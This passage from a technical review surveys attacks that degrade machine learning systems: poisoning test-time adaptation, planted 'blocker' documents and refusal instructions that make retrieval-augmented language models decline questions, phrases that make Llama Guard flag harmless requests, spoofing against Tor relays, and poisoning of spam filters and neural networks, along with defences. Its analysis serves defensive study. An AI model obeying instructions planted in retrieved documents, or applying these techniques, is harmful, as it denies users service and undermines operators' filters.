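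Other papers restrict the attacker in different ways. *R.I.P* (2024) studies an attacker who can only send queries and see the responses. The attack reuses a continually adapting model's incorrect predictions to push it towards collapse, where it gives nearly every input one of a few labels. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) covers models that adapt on many users' devices and periodically combine their updates. Its attack was stronger with full access but still worked without it, and it did more harm when the models combined updates more often.

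#### Defenses and the cost of adapting

One defense mixes the batch's mean with the training mean. In the ten-input example, the training mean is 0. Giving it a weight of 0.6 lowers the attacked mean from 1.9 to 0.76, and the classifier is right again. But the attacker can bring the errors back by raising his value above 26. Wu and colleagues combined this defense with an adversarially trained model and tested it against attacks that aimed to give one image a chosen wrong label. When 20 of 200 images were hostile, the attacks succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with 100% against an undefended model. They warn that an attacker with more images may still succeed.

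Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, replace the mean with the median. They prove that a single hostile value can move a mean as far as the attacker likes, while a median stays within the range of the harmless values as long as these are the majority. In the example, the median stays at 0 however large the hostile value becomes. The variance still grows, because they calculate it as the average squared distance from the median. They also tried a more robust measure of spread, but it made the model considerably less accurate.

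In the ImageNet-C tests, again with 20 hostile images in 200, the attack raised the error from 66.6% to 81.5% with the mean, but only from 69.6% to 69.7% with the median. Because the median's error is 3 points higher when there is no attack, it is the better choice only if the attacker reaches more than about 20% of batches.

Screening out suspicious inputs worked less well. Two existing methods ignore inputs the model is uncertain about, but the model tended to be confident about the hostile ones. When hostile inputs made up 20% of a batch, they still made up at least 15% of what remained after screening.

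The outputs are still class labels, so error rates and costs per error measure usability as before. The natural fallback is the same model with adaptation switched off. If its error is e_f, and the adapting model's error is e_a on clean batches and e_h on attacked ones, adaptation is worthwhile only while the share of attacked batches is below

(e_f − e_a)/(e_h − e_a)

Assuming an error rate of 60% without adaptation, the ImageNet-C figures from Wu and colleagues give a limit of 39%. An operator can also adapt the model to each input separately, which stops users from affecting one another this way, but Wu and colleagues note that such methods usually perform worse.

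### Documents that stop a system from answering

Many question-answering systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. An embedding model turns the question and each document into a list of numbers, and the system retrieves the few documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. If the collection includes web pages, reviews or customer feedback, an outsider can add to it.

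*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that most attacks of this kind try to produce wrong answers, and only some try to cause refusals or failures. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) planted a single "blocker" document meant to make the system refuse one particular question, on the grounds that it lacked information or that an answer would be harmful or misleading. A business owner could use such a document to keep bad reviews out of automatic summaries.

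The first part of a blocker is the question, which gets the document retrieved more than 97% of the time. The second part is a string of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) found by an automatic search. At each step, the search tries 32 replacements for one token and keeps the version that brings the system's reply closest in meaning to a refusal.

Shafran and colleagues tested this on six language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using questions that the system could answer before the attack. One blocker prevented answers to between 28% and 73% of these questions, depending on the model, the document collection and the kind of refusal, even though the system usually retrieved four harmless documents along with it. Planting an instruction to refuse sometimes worked better, succeeding up to 90% of the time, but it depends on the model following instructions in retrieved documents.

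The attacker needed the exact wording of the question and had to be able to edit his document and query the system repeatedly, but he didn't need to know which language model or embedding model the system used. The search took an average of 160 steps, or about 5,000 edits and queries, for each blocker. This would be impractical on a site that limits edits or that updates its index only once a day, unless the attacker could run the search on a copy of the system.

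Blockers made for one model rarely worked on another. Against eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they blocked answers to at most 13% of questions. When Shafran and colleagues optimized blockers directly against large models, they blocked answers to one of ten questions on GPT-4o and three of ten on both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ten questions per model are too few to show whether large models are safer, and all of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

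Each blocker interfered only with the question it targeted, so an attacker would need many of them to make a whole system unusable. This is easier if users often ask the same questions. If ten standard questions make up half of all queries, ten blockers that each have a 60% chance of working would block about 30% of queries. Shafran and colleagues left open whether one document could block a whole class of questions. *UniC-RAG* (2025) later presented an attack designed to affect many questions at once, with denial of service as one of its goals.

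The optimized blockers are easy to spot because they read like gibberish. Their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, averaged 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents. Rewording each question before the search cut the attack's success rate to 16% or less. But it also made the system decline 5% to 14% of questions it would otherwise have answered, and answer 6% to 10% it would otherwise have declined.

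#### Measuring refusals

Because a refusal is neither a right nor a wrong label, the closest equivalent to a false positive rate is the share of answerable questions that the system declines. Measuring this share requires judging which replies count as answers. Shafran and colleagues used GPT-4 and a search for the phrase "I don't know". Similarity of meaning was a poor substitute for these checks. One reply declined at length to say how many seasons a television series had, yet its similarity score was 0.78 with the real answer and only 0.34 with the refusal the attackers had aimed for.

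A count of refusals can also understate how often a system fails. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) describes attacks that produce vague, non-committal replies instead. An operator should therefore count the questions the system resolves rather than its refusals.

Let ρ be the share of answerable questions that the system declines, b the benefit of an answer and r the cost of a refusal. Ignoring wrong answers, the system is worth using if

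ρ < b/(b + r)

If an answer saves five minutes and a refusal wastes half a minute, the system is worth trying until it refuses 91% of questions. A retrieval system can therefore tolerate a far higher rate of refusals than a spam filter can of false positives, because the user sees the refusal and can look elsewhere.

This changes if the user believes the refusal. Someone who asks whether a contractor has a criminal record may hire him after being told that the documents contain no information. If that mistake does as much harm as losing 50 minutes of work, the limit falls to 9%. Shafran and colleagues point out that a refusal is harder to check than a false statement, and that people are used to language models declining to answer.

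### Safety filters that block harmless requests

Companies that offer language models often put a filter in front of them that classifies each request as safe or unsafe. Most attacks on these filters are meant to get harmful requests through, but Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tried to make the filters block harmless requests.

A program's requests all share a prompt template, the fixed text that the program wraps around everything its user types. The attacker adds a short phrase to the template, so the filter judges every request with the phrase included. To find a phrase, the researchers started from text that the filter flags and repeatedly replaced or deleted parts of it, keeping versions that still triggered the filter but were shorter and less obviously harmful.

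An attacker with full knowledge of Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, made it flag 97% of harmless requests by adding phrases of about 30 characters to them. The requests included general questions, programming tasks and mathematics problems, and the phrases worked best on short requests. Inserting the phrases at a random place instead of at the end lowered the rate to about 84%. An attacker who could only query the filter got it to flag about 85%.

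The same kind of search made GPT-4o, which refuses requests itself, decline no more than 16% of them. Phrases made for Llama Guard 3 affected only 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models that reason step by step are less sensitive to meaningless phrases, but this is uncertain because GPT-4o is not usually considered a reasoning model.

The attacker needs a way to change the template, such as exploiting a flaw in the user's software or publishing a doctored template for people to download. An attacker who exploits a software flaw could often disable the program outright, but a filter that keeps rejecting requests is less obviously an attack.

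A filter does output a class label, so its false positive rate is still the right measure of the filter itself. The user, however, cares about the share of harmless requests that get a useful reply. If the filter wrongly blocks a share FPR and the model behind it declines a share ρ of the rest, this is

(1 − FPR)·(1 − ρ)

With a false positive rate of 97%, at most 3% of harmless requests succeed, which amounts to an outage. The user usually can't see what the filter blocked or turn the filter off, as the owner of a spam filter can, so he can only switch to another service or use the same one with a clean template.

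The defenses that Zhang and colleagues tested did a lot of damage themselves. With two of them, filters caught less than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones, even without an attack. By the break-even formula, if 1% of requests are harmful, such a filter is better than none only if missing a harmful request is more than 33 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Zhang and colleagues recommend that users check the template when many requests fail, which seems a better remedy.

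### Getting an innocent host blocked

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues described a similar, hypothetical attack on network security. In their example, a system learns to recognize intrusions and blocks any host (a computer on the network) that seems to send them. An attacker sends intrusions with a legitimate host's address as their source, so the system blocks that host. The attacker can forge, or spoof, this address because a packet's sender writes the source address on it.

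Something similar happened to Tor, a network that hides its users' identities by routing their traffic through thousands of volunteer-run computers called relays. According to SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network*, the attack began on October 20, 2024. Someone sent connection requests around the internet that falsely listed the relays' addresses as their source. Osservatorio Nessuno's *censorship attack against the tor network* (2024) explains that the attacker targeted honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attacks, and networks whose intrusion detection systems send complaints, some of them automatically. The complaints went to the companies that hosted the relays, and some of these companies took relays offline.

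Very little forged traffic was enough to cause a complaint. In the tor-relays mailing list thread *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*, one relay operator reported that his hosting company had forwarded a complaint about nine connection attempts over two days. Investigators found the source and had it shut down on November 7, according to the Tor Project's account of the incident, *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024).

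OCCRP's *unknown hackers crashed the darknet during the us election* cites a Tor Project employee who estimated that between 50 and 150 relays were temporarily shut down. But on the mailing list, Enkidu (2024) quotes a project message that mentions "only a few relays". The project maintains that its users noticed nothing.

None of these accounts mentions a learned classifier. Fixed rules could have triggered the complaints, and the hosting companies decided how to respond. The case therefore shows that spoofing can get innocent hosts shut down, but not that anyone has done this by misleading a learning system. The detectors also correctly flagged the traffic as suspicious but attributed it to the wrong sender, an error that a more accurate traffic classifier would not have corrected.

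A blocker can avoid the error by acting only on completed connections. To complete a connection, the sender normally has to answer a reply, but the reply to a forged request goes to the real owner of the address, so the attacker never sees it.

An average false positive rate is a poor measure of the harm from this kind of attack. If a system wrongly blocks one legitimate host in 10,000, its false positive rate over hosts is only 0.01%, but the blocked host has lost all service. Operators should therefore measure how much legitimate traffic gets through for each host as well as in total. The harm to a host's users also depends on whether another host can replace it. Tor could route traffic through other relays, but a shop with a single server would have lost its customers until someone removed the block.

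## How can poisoned training data turn a filter against legitimate traffic?

An attacker can make a filter block legitimate traffic by putting features of that traffic into the hostile examples the filter learns from. Some of the first demonstrations concerned worms, programs that copy themselves between computers over a network. An intrusion detection system can block a known worm by looking for its signature, a pattern of bytes in the worm's traffic. Worms can spread faster than people can write signatures, so researchers built programs to generate signatures automatically. One of these programs, *Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004), first looks for computers that behave as if infected, for example by scanning the network, and then derives signatures from patterns in the traffic those computers send.

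### Worm detectors

In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) showed how an attacker can turn Autograph, a program that derives blocking rules from network traffic, against the network it protects. In Barreno and colleagues' summary, the attacker's computer scans the network until Autograph classifies that computer as infected. It then sends packets that imitate ordinary requests for a resource on the network. Autograph derives a rule from these packets, and the rule blocks everyone's requests for that resource.

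An obvious defense is to test each new signature on a stored sample of normal traffic and discard any that match. Chung and Mok (2007), in *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, argue that this fails when normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and present two attacks that get past the check. They tried the attacks on two later signature generators, Polygraph and Hamsa. Their experiments and analysis indicated that the attacks would block between 10% and 100% of web requests to CNN.com, Amazon.com and Google.com.

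The original attack works because Autograph mistakes harmless packets for worm traffic. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, found that an attacker can succeed even if every training example has the right label. He sends real worm traffic but adds features that the worm doesn't need. One version of Polygraph scores traffic by multiplying a ratio for each suspicious feature it contains:

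score = ∏ P(feature | worm) / P(feature | normal)

The two probabilities are the shares of worm examples and normal examples that contain the feature. Polygraph uses only features that are more common in worms. It blocks anything that scores above a threshold, which it sets to block at most a small share F of the normal examples.

Suppose that ten features always appear together, in 5% of normal requests. The attacker adds three of the ten, picked at random, to each copy of the worm. Each feature then appears in 30% of worm examples, so its ratio is 30%/5%, or 6. A normal request with all ten features scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. A copy of the worm gets only 6³, or 216, from its three extra features. If the features the worm needs appear in every copy and in one normal request in 10,000, they multiply its score by 10,000, to about 2.2 million. Any threshold low enough to block the worm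 also blocks the 5% of normal requests that contain all ten features.

If F is less than 5%, Polygraph has to let every copy of the worm through. If F is higher, it blocks the normal requests, and the attacker can choose which kind by choosing the features. Collecting more copies of the worm doesn't help, because they contain the same mix of features. Newsome and colleagues calculated that this "correlated outlier attack" works for a wide range of settings. However, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) points out that Newsome's team did not test it on a real system.

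The attacker also has to guess how common his chosen features are in a sample of normal traffic that he can't see. He can reduce the guesswork by sending harmless traffic with those features in advance, so that it ends up in the sample. He can do this before he has found a weakness for the worm to exploit.

Extra features can also make a detector miss worms without blocking anything legitimate. Another version of Polygraph blocks only traffic that contains every feature shared by all its worm examples. The attacker puts 400 unnecessary features into every copy of the worm and drops one each time Polygraph updates its signature, so the updated signature no longer matches the worm. In a model by Newsome and colleagues, a worm that could infect a million computers infected about 330,000 before Polygraph had an accurate signature, compared with about 5,000 without the extra features.

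Researchers have suggested that the correlated outlier attack would also work on spam filters. For example, a spammer could add words to his messages that tend to occur together in job offers. A filter that learned to block those messages might then block real job offers too.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

Nelson and colleagues attacked the spam filter SpamBayes, which people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. SpamBayes gives a raw score to each token, meaning a word or other string of characters, according to how often it appears in the two kinds of training messages:

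P(w) = (share of spam containing w) / (share of spam containing w + share of legitimate mail containing w)

A word that appears only in spam has a raw score of 1, and one that appears only in legitimate mail has a raw score of 0. Because a few messages are weak evidence, the filter mixes the raw score with a default value x:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets how much weight the default gets. To classify a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words with scores furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent tests:

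I = (1 + H − S)/2

H = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2·Σ ln f(w))

S = 1 − χ²₂ₙ(−2·Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

Here n is the number of words used, and χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. If most words have scores near 1, H is close to 1 and S is close to 0, so I is close to 1. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if I is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure in between.

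### Putting a dictionary in the spam

In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages that contain a very long list of ordinary words. Once the filter trains on these messages as spam, it treats the words as signs of spam. Suppose an inbox has 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages, and the attacker adds ten messages that each contain the whole list. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, the scores of words that had never appeared in spam change as follows:

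| Legitimate training messages containing the word | Score before the attack | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The attack has the most effect on rare words, because ten attack messages are enough to outweigh the little evidence the filter has about them. But as Huang and colleagues point out, a rare word is less likely to appear in the next legitimate message. If there is no limit on the length of his messages, the attacker does best by including every word he can, because adding a word never changes the score of another word, and a higher word score never lowers the message score I.

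Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write the body of his messages but had little control over their headers and none over their labels. He doesn't need to control the labels, because his messages are spam and a user who labels mail by hand will mark them that way. A filter that retrains on all incoming mail will include them. Some filters retrain only on their own mistakes, and to poison these the attacker must write messages that they currently misclassify. In the researchers' scenario, an organization trains one filter on everyone's mail, perhaps once a week, so messages to a few employees can affect the whole staff.

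The experiments used messages from a public collection of 92,189 emails, mostly based on the mail of the energy company Enron. The researchers tried two real word lists, the 98,568 words in the Aspell spell-checker and the 90,000 most common words in a collection of posts to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. They also simulated an ideal attack that included every possible token. Barreno and colleagues report results for inboxes of about 1,000 messages in which attack messages made up 1% of the training data. The average in the last column weights legitimate mail and spam equally.

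| Attack | Legitimate mail recognized | Legitimate mail marked as spam | Spam recognized | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 0% | 80% | 88.5% |
| Aspell list | 66% | 12% | 98% | 82% |
| Usenet list | 47% | 24% | 99% | 73% |
| All tokens | 4.6% | 83% | 100% | 52% |

The Usenet list did more damage than the Aspell list because it includes slang and common misspellings. As with the Aspell attack, the average hides much of the damage. Even the all-token attack leaves the average at 52%, about what the owner would get by blocking every message.

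All three attacks push the false positive rate above 10%, the level at which Barreno and colleagues consider a spam filter unusable. According to the break-even formula, the filter is worth using after the Aspell attack only if losing a legitimate message is less than about eight times as bad as seeing a spam message. After the Usenet attack, the limit is about four times. Both figures assume that the filter delivers unsure messages and that half of all mail is spam.

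#### One percent of the messages, most of the words

An attacker who supplies 1% of the training messages can control far more than 1% of the text. In a test with 10,000 training messages, Nelson and colleagues found that 204 attack messages containing the Usenet word list, about 2% of the total, had 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. The attacker therefore controlled about 86% of the tokens.

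In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) suggested limiting the number of tokens that the filter learns from each message, which could force the attacker to send many more messages. With a limit of 500 tokens, the attacker would need 180 messages to get the 90,000-word list into the training data once. Including it ten times, which takes only ten messages (1% of a 1,000-message inbox) without the limit, would take 1,800 messages, more than the whole inbox.

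The attack may also be less effective on larger inboxes. With 10,000 messages and 1% poison, the Usenet attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, counting unsure messages as errors, compared with 53% in the smaller inboxes. This is probably because a filter trained on more mail has already learned most of the words that legitimate senders use. The experiments tested only SpamBayes. Nelson and colleagues mention that the spam filter SpamAssassin has a similar learning component but combines it with other methods, so the same attack may do less damage there.

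### Blocking one message

An attacker who wants to block only one message, such as the customer's order in the earlier example, needs to include only the words he expects it to contain in his attack emails. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack.

Barreno and colleagues tested focused attacks that again made up 1% of inboxes of about 1,000 messages. When the attacker guessed 10% of the words in the target message, the filter still recognized 78% of the targets as legitimate. That share fell to 30% when he guessed 30% of the words, and to 5.8% when he guessed half. With half the words guessed, the filter marked most of the blocked targets as unsure, so the attack would often fail against a user who reads unsure messages. When he guessed 90% of the words, the filter marked 79% of the targets as spam.

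An earlier test by Nelson and colleagues found a weaker effect. When the attacker guessed half of the target's words and added 100 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. The larger inbox and the sample of only 20 targets may explain part of the difference. In both tests, the attacker could succeed without knowing the whole message because the spam scores of the words he guessed rose much more than those of the other words fell. The other words' scores fell slightly because the attack messages didn't contain them, so they appeared in a smaller share of spam.

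### Rejecting harmful training messages

The same researchers proposed a defense called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each new message before the filter trains on it. In the 2010 version, the operator draws three pairs of samples from existing mail, each pair consisting of 100 training messages and 100 test messages. For each pair, he trains one filter without the new message and one with it, and compares how well they classify the test messages. He also does this for 50 ordinary messages to learn how much a harmless message typically changes the results. He leaves the new message out of the training data if the change in accuracy on either spam or legitimate mail is more than three standard deviations below the median change for the ordinary messages.

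The effect of a single message is easier to see in a small training sample, because one message among 100 is a 1% poisoning attack, while one among 10,000 has little effect on a filter. RONI rejected every dictionary message in the tests, including those with the two real word lists. The filter then recognized 95% of legitimate mail and 87% of spam, the same rates as when RONI ran without an attack.

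RONI also rejected about 3% of ordinary messages. Removing them from the training data lowered the share of legitimate mail that the filter recognized from 97% to 95%, but raised the share of spam it recognized from 80% to 87%. Barreno and colleagues suggest that some ordinary messages harm the filter's accuracy more than they help it.

RONI did much worse against focused attacks. The quiz messages usually have little in common with the one message the attacker wants to block, so accuracy on the quiz hardly changes. RONI rejected 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when he knew all of them. In the second case, the filter recognized 21% of the targets, up from none without RONI. An attacker might also get a dictionary past RONI by spreading it over many short messages that each do little harm, though he would need to send far more of them.

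The defense also made training about 100 times as long in the researchers' unoptimized experiments, so training that normally takes an hour would take about four days. The operator could shorten this by running the tests in parallel. RONI may also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam because they look more like legitimate mail than like earlier spam, and the filter would then take longer to learn to block it.

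Nelson and colleagues tried a defense that needs less computation. It leaves the poisoned messages in the training data but adjusts the two thresholds for the score I. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail alike, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail. The operator trains the filter on half of the training data and uses the scores of the other half to choose new thresholds. The new thresholds stopped the filter from marking any legitimate mail as spam, but the filter labeled almost all spam as unsure, even with only 1% poison, so the user has to sort it by hand.

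### What an attacker can force on any learner

Some damage from poisoning is unavoidable, whatever the learning algorithm. Kearns and Li proved a limit of this kind in 1993, which Barreno and colleagues summarize. They considered an attacker who has complete control over a share β of the training examples, including their labels, and a learner that should, with high probability, find a rule with an error rate of at most ε. In general, the attacker can prevent this if

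β ≥ ε/(1 + ε)

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a share ε of all mail consists of copies of one newsletter, and only the training data can show whether it is spam. Correctly labeled copies from the clean part of the data make up a share (1 − β)·ε of the training set. The attacker adds copies with the opposite label. If he adds as many as there are correct ones, the data no longer shows which label is right. Whichever label the learner assigns could be wrong for every copy, for an error rate of ε. The attacker's share β is large enough when β = (1 − β)·ε, or β = ε/(1 + ε).

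Solving for ε gives the error rate that the attacker can force on any learner:

ε = β/(1 − β)

An attacker who controls 1% of the training data can force an error rate of about 1%. With 10% he can force about 11%, and with a third he can force 50%, which is no better than guessing between two classes.

SpamBayes did far worse than this. With 1% poison, its average error rose by 6.5 percentage points under the Aspell attack, 15.5 under the Usenet attack and 36 under the all-token attack, even though the attacker couldn't choose labels. The collapse therefore came from how SpamBayes learns, not from a limit that applies to every learner. The RONI results support this, since the same filter was about as accurate as before the attack once the operator removed the dictionary messages.

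The formula gives the least damage that a capable attacker can do, so the damage to a practical spam filter may be more than 1%. Kearns and Li showed that some learners come close to this limit, but only for certain classes of problem. Their model also assumes that all examples other than the attacker's are correct, while real users sometimes mislabel their mail.

### Breakdown point and influence

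In robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate some bad data, one measure of a learner's vulnerability is its breakdown point. This is the smallest share of bad data that lets an attacker move the result as far as he likes. A single bad value is enough to do this to a mean, so the mean's breakdown point approaches zero as the data set grows. The median has a breakdown point of one half.

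The influence function measures the effect of a very small amount of bad data. For a statistic T, clean data P and a bad value z, it is

IF(z) = lim [T((1 − t)·P + t·δ_z) − T(P)] / t, as t approaches 0

where δ_z stands for data that all have the value z, and t is their share of the total. For the mean, this works out to z minus the clean mean, which has no upper limit. If clean values average 20 and the attacker replaces a random 1% of them with 10,020, the mean rises by about 100. The influence on a median is normally bounded.

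The two measures apply less directly to SpamBayes. A word's score always lies between 0 and 1, so an attacker can't move it without limit. But the score depends on the ratio between two shares, and when both are small, a slight change in one can change the score a lot. In the example above, the score of a word found in 1% of legitimate mail rose from 0.08 to 0.65 when the attacker put the word into about 2% of the spam. The same ten messages changed the scores of tens of thousands of other words.

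For a classifier, a more useful breakdown point may be the share of poisoned training data at which it does no better than giving every input the same answer. By this measure, the all-token attack almost breaks SpamBayes at 1% poison, where its average accuracy is 52%, compared with 50% for blocking all mail. An attack using real word lists would need more poison to have the same effect.

Barreno and colleagues recommend looking for learning procedures with a high breakdown point and bounded influence. They cite Christmann and Steinwart, who found that certain common penalties for wrong answers, together with a suitable penalty on complicated rules, give bounded influence. A learner needs both properties, because bounded influence concerns only tiny amounts of poison and doesn't rule out a collapse when 5% of the training data is poisoned. Barreno and colleagues also warn that protecting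 a learner from the worst attacks generally makes it less accurate on average.

#### Combining several filters

An operator can instead run several filters and weight each one according to how well it has done so far. The aim is to keep regret small. Regret is the total loss of the combination minus the total loss of the single filter that did best over the whole period. For some versions of this problem, some weighting rules have an average regret per message that approaches zero over time, even if the attacker changes strategy after every message.

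An operator can combine several filters and use correctly labeled mail to adjust how much weight each one gets. If one of the filters is an old version that no longer trains on new mail, poisoning the others can't make the combination much worse than the old version in the long run. But an attack can do a lot of damage before the operator has enough correct labels to adjust the weights.

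## How far can an attacker lower a neural network's accuracy through its training or its weights?

An attacker can poison SpamBayes without any calculation, because adding another word to his messages never weakens the attack. But to poison a neural network, he has to work out which training examples will do the most harm, and that depends on how training will adjust the network's parameters, or weights, in response to them.

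Researchers write this as a problem with two levels:

maximize L(D_v, w*) over D_p, where w* minimizes L(D_c ∪ D_p, w)

On the lower level, the victim trains as usual, looking for the weights w that minimize the average penalty L over his clean data D_c and the attacker's poison D_p combined, and ends up with w*. On the upper level, the attacker chooses D_p to make w* perform as badly as possible on D_v, a sample of clean data that represents the inputs the deployed model will receive. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) treats this as a game in which the attacker moves first and must predict the victim's response.

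The attacker's budget here is the ratio r of poison examples to clean ones, so the attacker's share of the whole training set is β = r/(1 + r). Three poison examples for every 100 clean ones make up 2.9% of the training set, and 100 for every 100 make up half.

### From support vector machines to deep networks

To improve a poison example x, the attacker needs to know how the clean error would change if he altered x slightly. By the chain rule, this is

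dL/dx = dL/dw* · dw*/dx

The first factor is easy to compute. The second, which describes how the finished model would change if the victim retrained on the altered example, is hard to compute.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov solved this problem in 2012 for support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Training such a machine is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck at a low point of the penalty that isn't the lowest. The solution satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker equations and depends only on the examples at the margin or on the wrong side of it. The attacker can differentiate these equations to find exactly how the boundary shifts when he moves a poison example. He then moves the example in the direction that raises the error on clean data, and repeats. According to Lu and colleagues, the original attack used only 100 training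 images, all of the digits 1 and 7. When Lu and colleagues enlarged the training set and kept r at 3%, the attack did less damage.

For a network, the attacker can start from the fact that the gradient of the training penalty F is zero at a minimum. Differentiating that condition gives

dw*/dx = −H⁻¹ · ∂²F/∂w∂x

where H is the table of second derivatives of F, with one row and one column for each weight. ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million weights, so its H would have more than 100 trillion entries. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum and would return to nearly the same one after a small change in the data. A deep network has many low points, and the victim may start from different random weights and end up at another. Poison that ruins the network the attacker simulated may then do little to the one the victim trains.

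Lu and colleagues need only the product of H⁻¹ and one vector, so they approximate that product step by step without writing out H. They also train a second network to produce all the poison images together. After each update to the poison, they train the simulated victim for 20 steps. The images keep their original labels. The attack took 75 hours against a small network that classifies MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An earlier method, the back-gradient attack of 2017, took 2,153 hours and lowered accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points.

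The attacker in these tests knew the training data, the network's design and the training procedure. With r at 3%, the attacker lowered the MNIST network's accuracy from 99.13% to 98.02%, and that of ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs from 94.95% to 89.41%. Both networks made more than twice as many errors as before.

### Working backwards from a bad model

A year later, the same researchers got much more damage out of the same budget. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) first alter a trained network's weights directly until it performs badly, and then look for poison that would make ordinary training end at those weights. Training settles where the gradients cancel, so the poison has to satisfy

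g(clean data; w) + r·g(poison; w) = 0

where g is the average gradient at the bad weights w. The attack adjusts the poison images to bring this sum as close to zero as it can, which doesn't require simulating the victim's training.

The equation also shows when the budget is too small. In logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, let t be an example's score, positive if the classifier gets the example right. The example contributes −t/(1 + eᵗ) to the gradient in the direction of w. Misclassified examples contribute positive amounts, so a bad model usually has a positive average G on clean data. The poison has to cancel it, but −t/(1 + eᵗ) is never below about −0.28, however extreme the example. The attacker therefore needs

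r ≥ G/0.28

If G is 0.14, the attacker needs at least one poison example for every two clean ones. On a small artificial data set, the attack lowered logistic regression's accuracy from 100% to zero when r was above this threshold, but not when it was below. Least-squares regression has no such threshold, because a single example can shift the model by any amount, just as a single value can shift a mean. For neural networks, a similar condition is necessary for the attack to succeed but may not be sufficient.

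The table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost in both sets of experiments. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | 2022 attack, r = 3% | 2023 attack, r = 3% | 2023 attack, r = 10% | 2023 attack, r = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 2.8 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 1.1 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
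| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 5.5 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 4.4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 |

The damage grows much more slowly than the amount of poison. For ResNet-18, the first 3% of poison lowers accuracy by 13.7 points, and raising r from 3% to 100% lowers it by only another 4.6. This is partly because the attack steers ResNet-18 toward a bad model chosen by the researchers. That target was only 21.7 points less accurate than the clean model, so poison that reproduced it perfectly would have lowered accuracy by no more than that. The researchers could have chosen a worse target, but the threshold would then have been higher.

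The 2023 figures also depend on poison that a simple check would catch, because the MNIST images could contain values outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues clipped them to that range, the accuracy loss at r = 3% fell from 9.6 to 5.9 points for the convolutional network and from about 23 to 11 for logistic regression. A defense called Sever, which removes training examples with unusual gradients, lowered the convolutional network's loss further, to 4.4 points. The ResNet-18 results also appear to come from unclipped images.

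A defense can lower accuracy more than the attack it is meant to stop. An operator can divide the training data into many parts, train a model on each and take a majority vote, so that a few poison examples can change only a few votes. With 1,200 parts, this lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy from 99.1% to 95.5%, a loss of 3.6 points. The attack that the researchers tested it against, with r at 0.8%, lowered the undefended network's accuracy by only 2.8 points.

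### Do deep networks resist indiscriminate poisoning?

Deep networks seem to resist careless poisoning. In 2022, Lu and colleagues added wrongly labeled examples to the training data. With r at 3%, the MNIST network lost 0.01 points of accuracy and ResNet-18 lost 0.16. Even with as many wrongly labeled examples as clean ones, the MNIST networks lost at most 0.1 points. This is surprising if the wrong labels all followed one rule, because most digits would then have had about as many wrong labels as right ones.

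In other experiments, neural networks were less resistant to wrong labels. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data*, flipped labels in tables of personal records, generated artificial records from them and trained classifiers on those artificial records. A small neural network's accuracy fell by about 3% with a tenth of the labels flipped, 4% with three tenths and 44% with half. This pattern makes sense for data with two classes, because the right label is still the more common one as long as fewer than half are wrong. When exactly half are wrong, the labels give no information about the right answer.

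Carefully chosen poison does much more damage. At r = 3%, the 2023 attack raised ResNet-18's error rate from 5% to 19%. That 14-point rise is far above the 3% error that an attacker can force on any learner in the worst case under the Kearns and Li bound, so most of the damage is specific to the network and its training. On MNIST, the convolutional network still lost less accuracy than logistic regression, 20 points compared with 64 at r = 10%. But a network's resistance to wrong labels and the attacks of 2022 is poor evidence that it will resist better attacks, since one change of method more than doubled ResNet-18's loss of accuracy.

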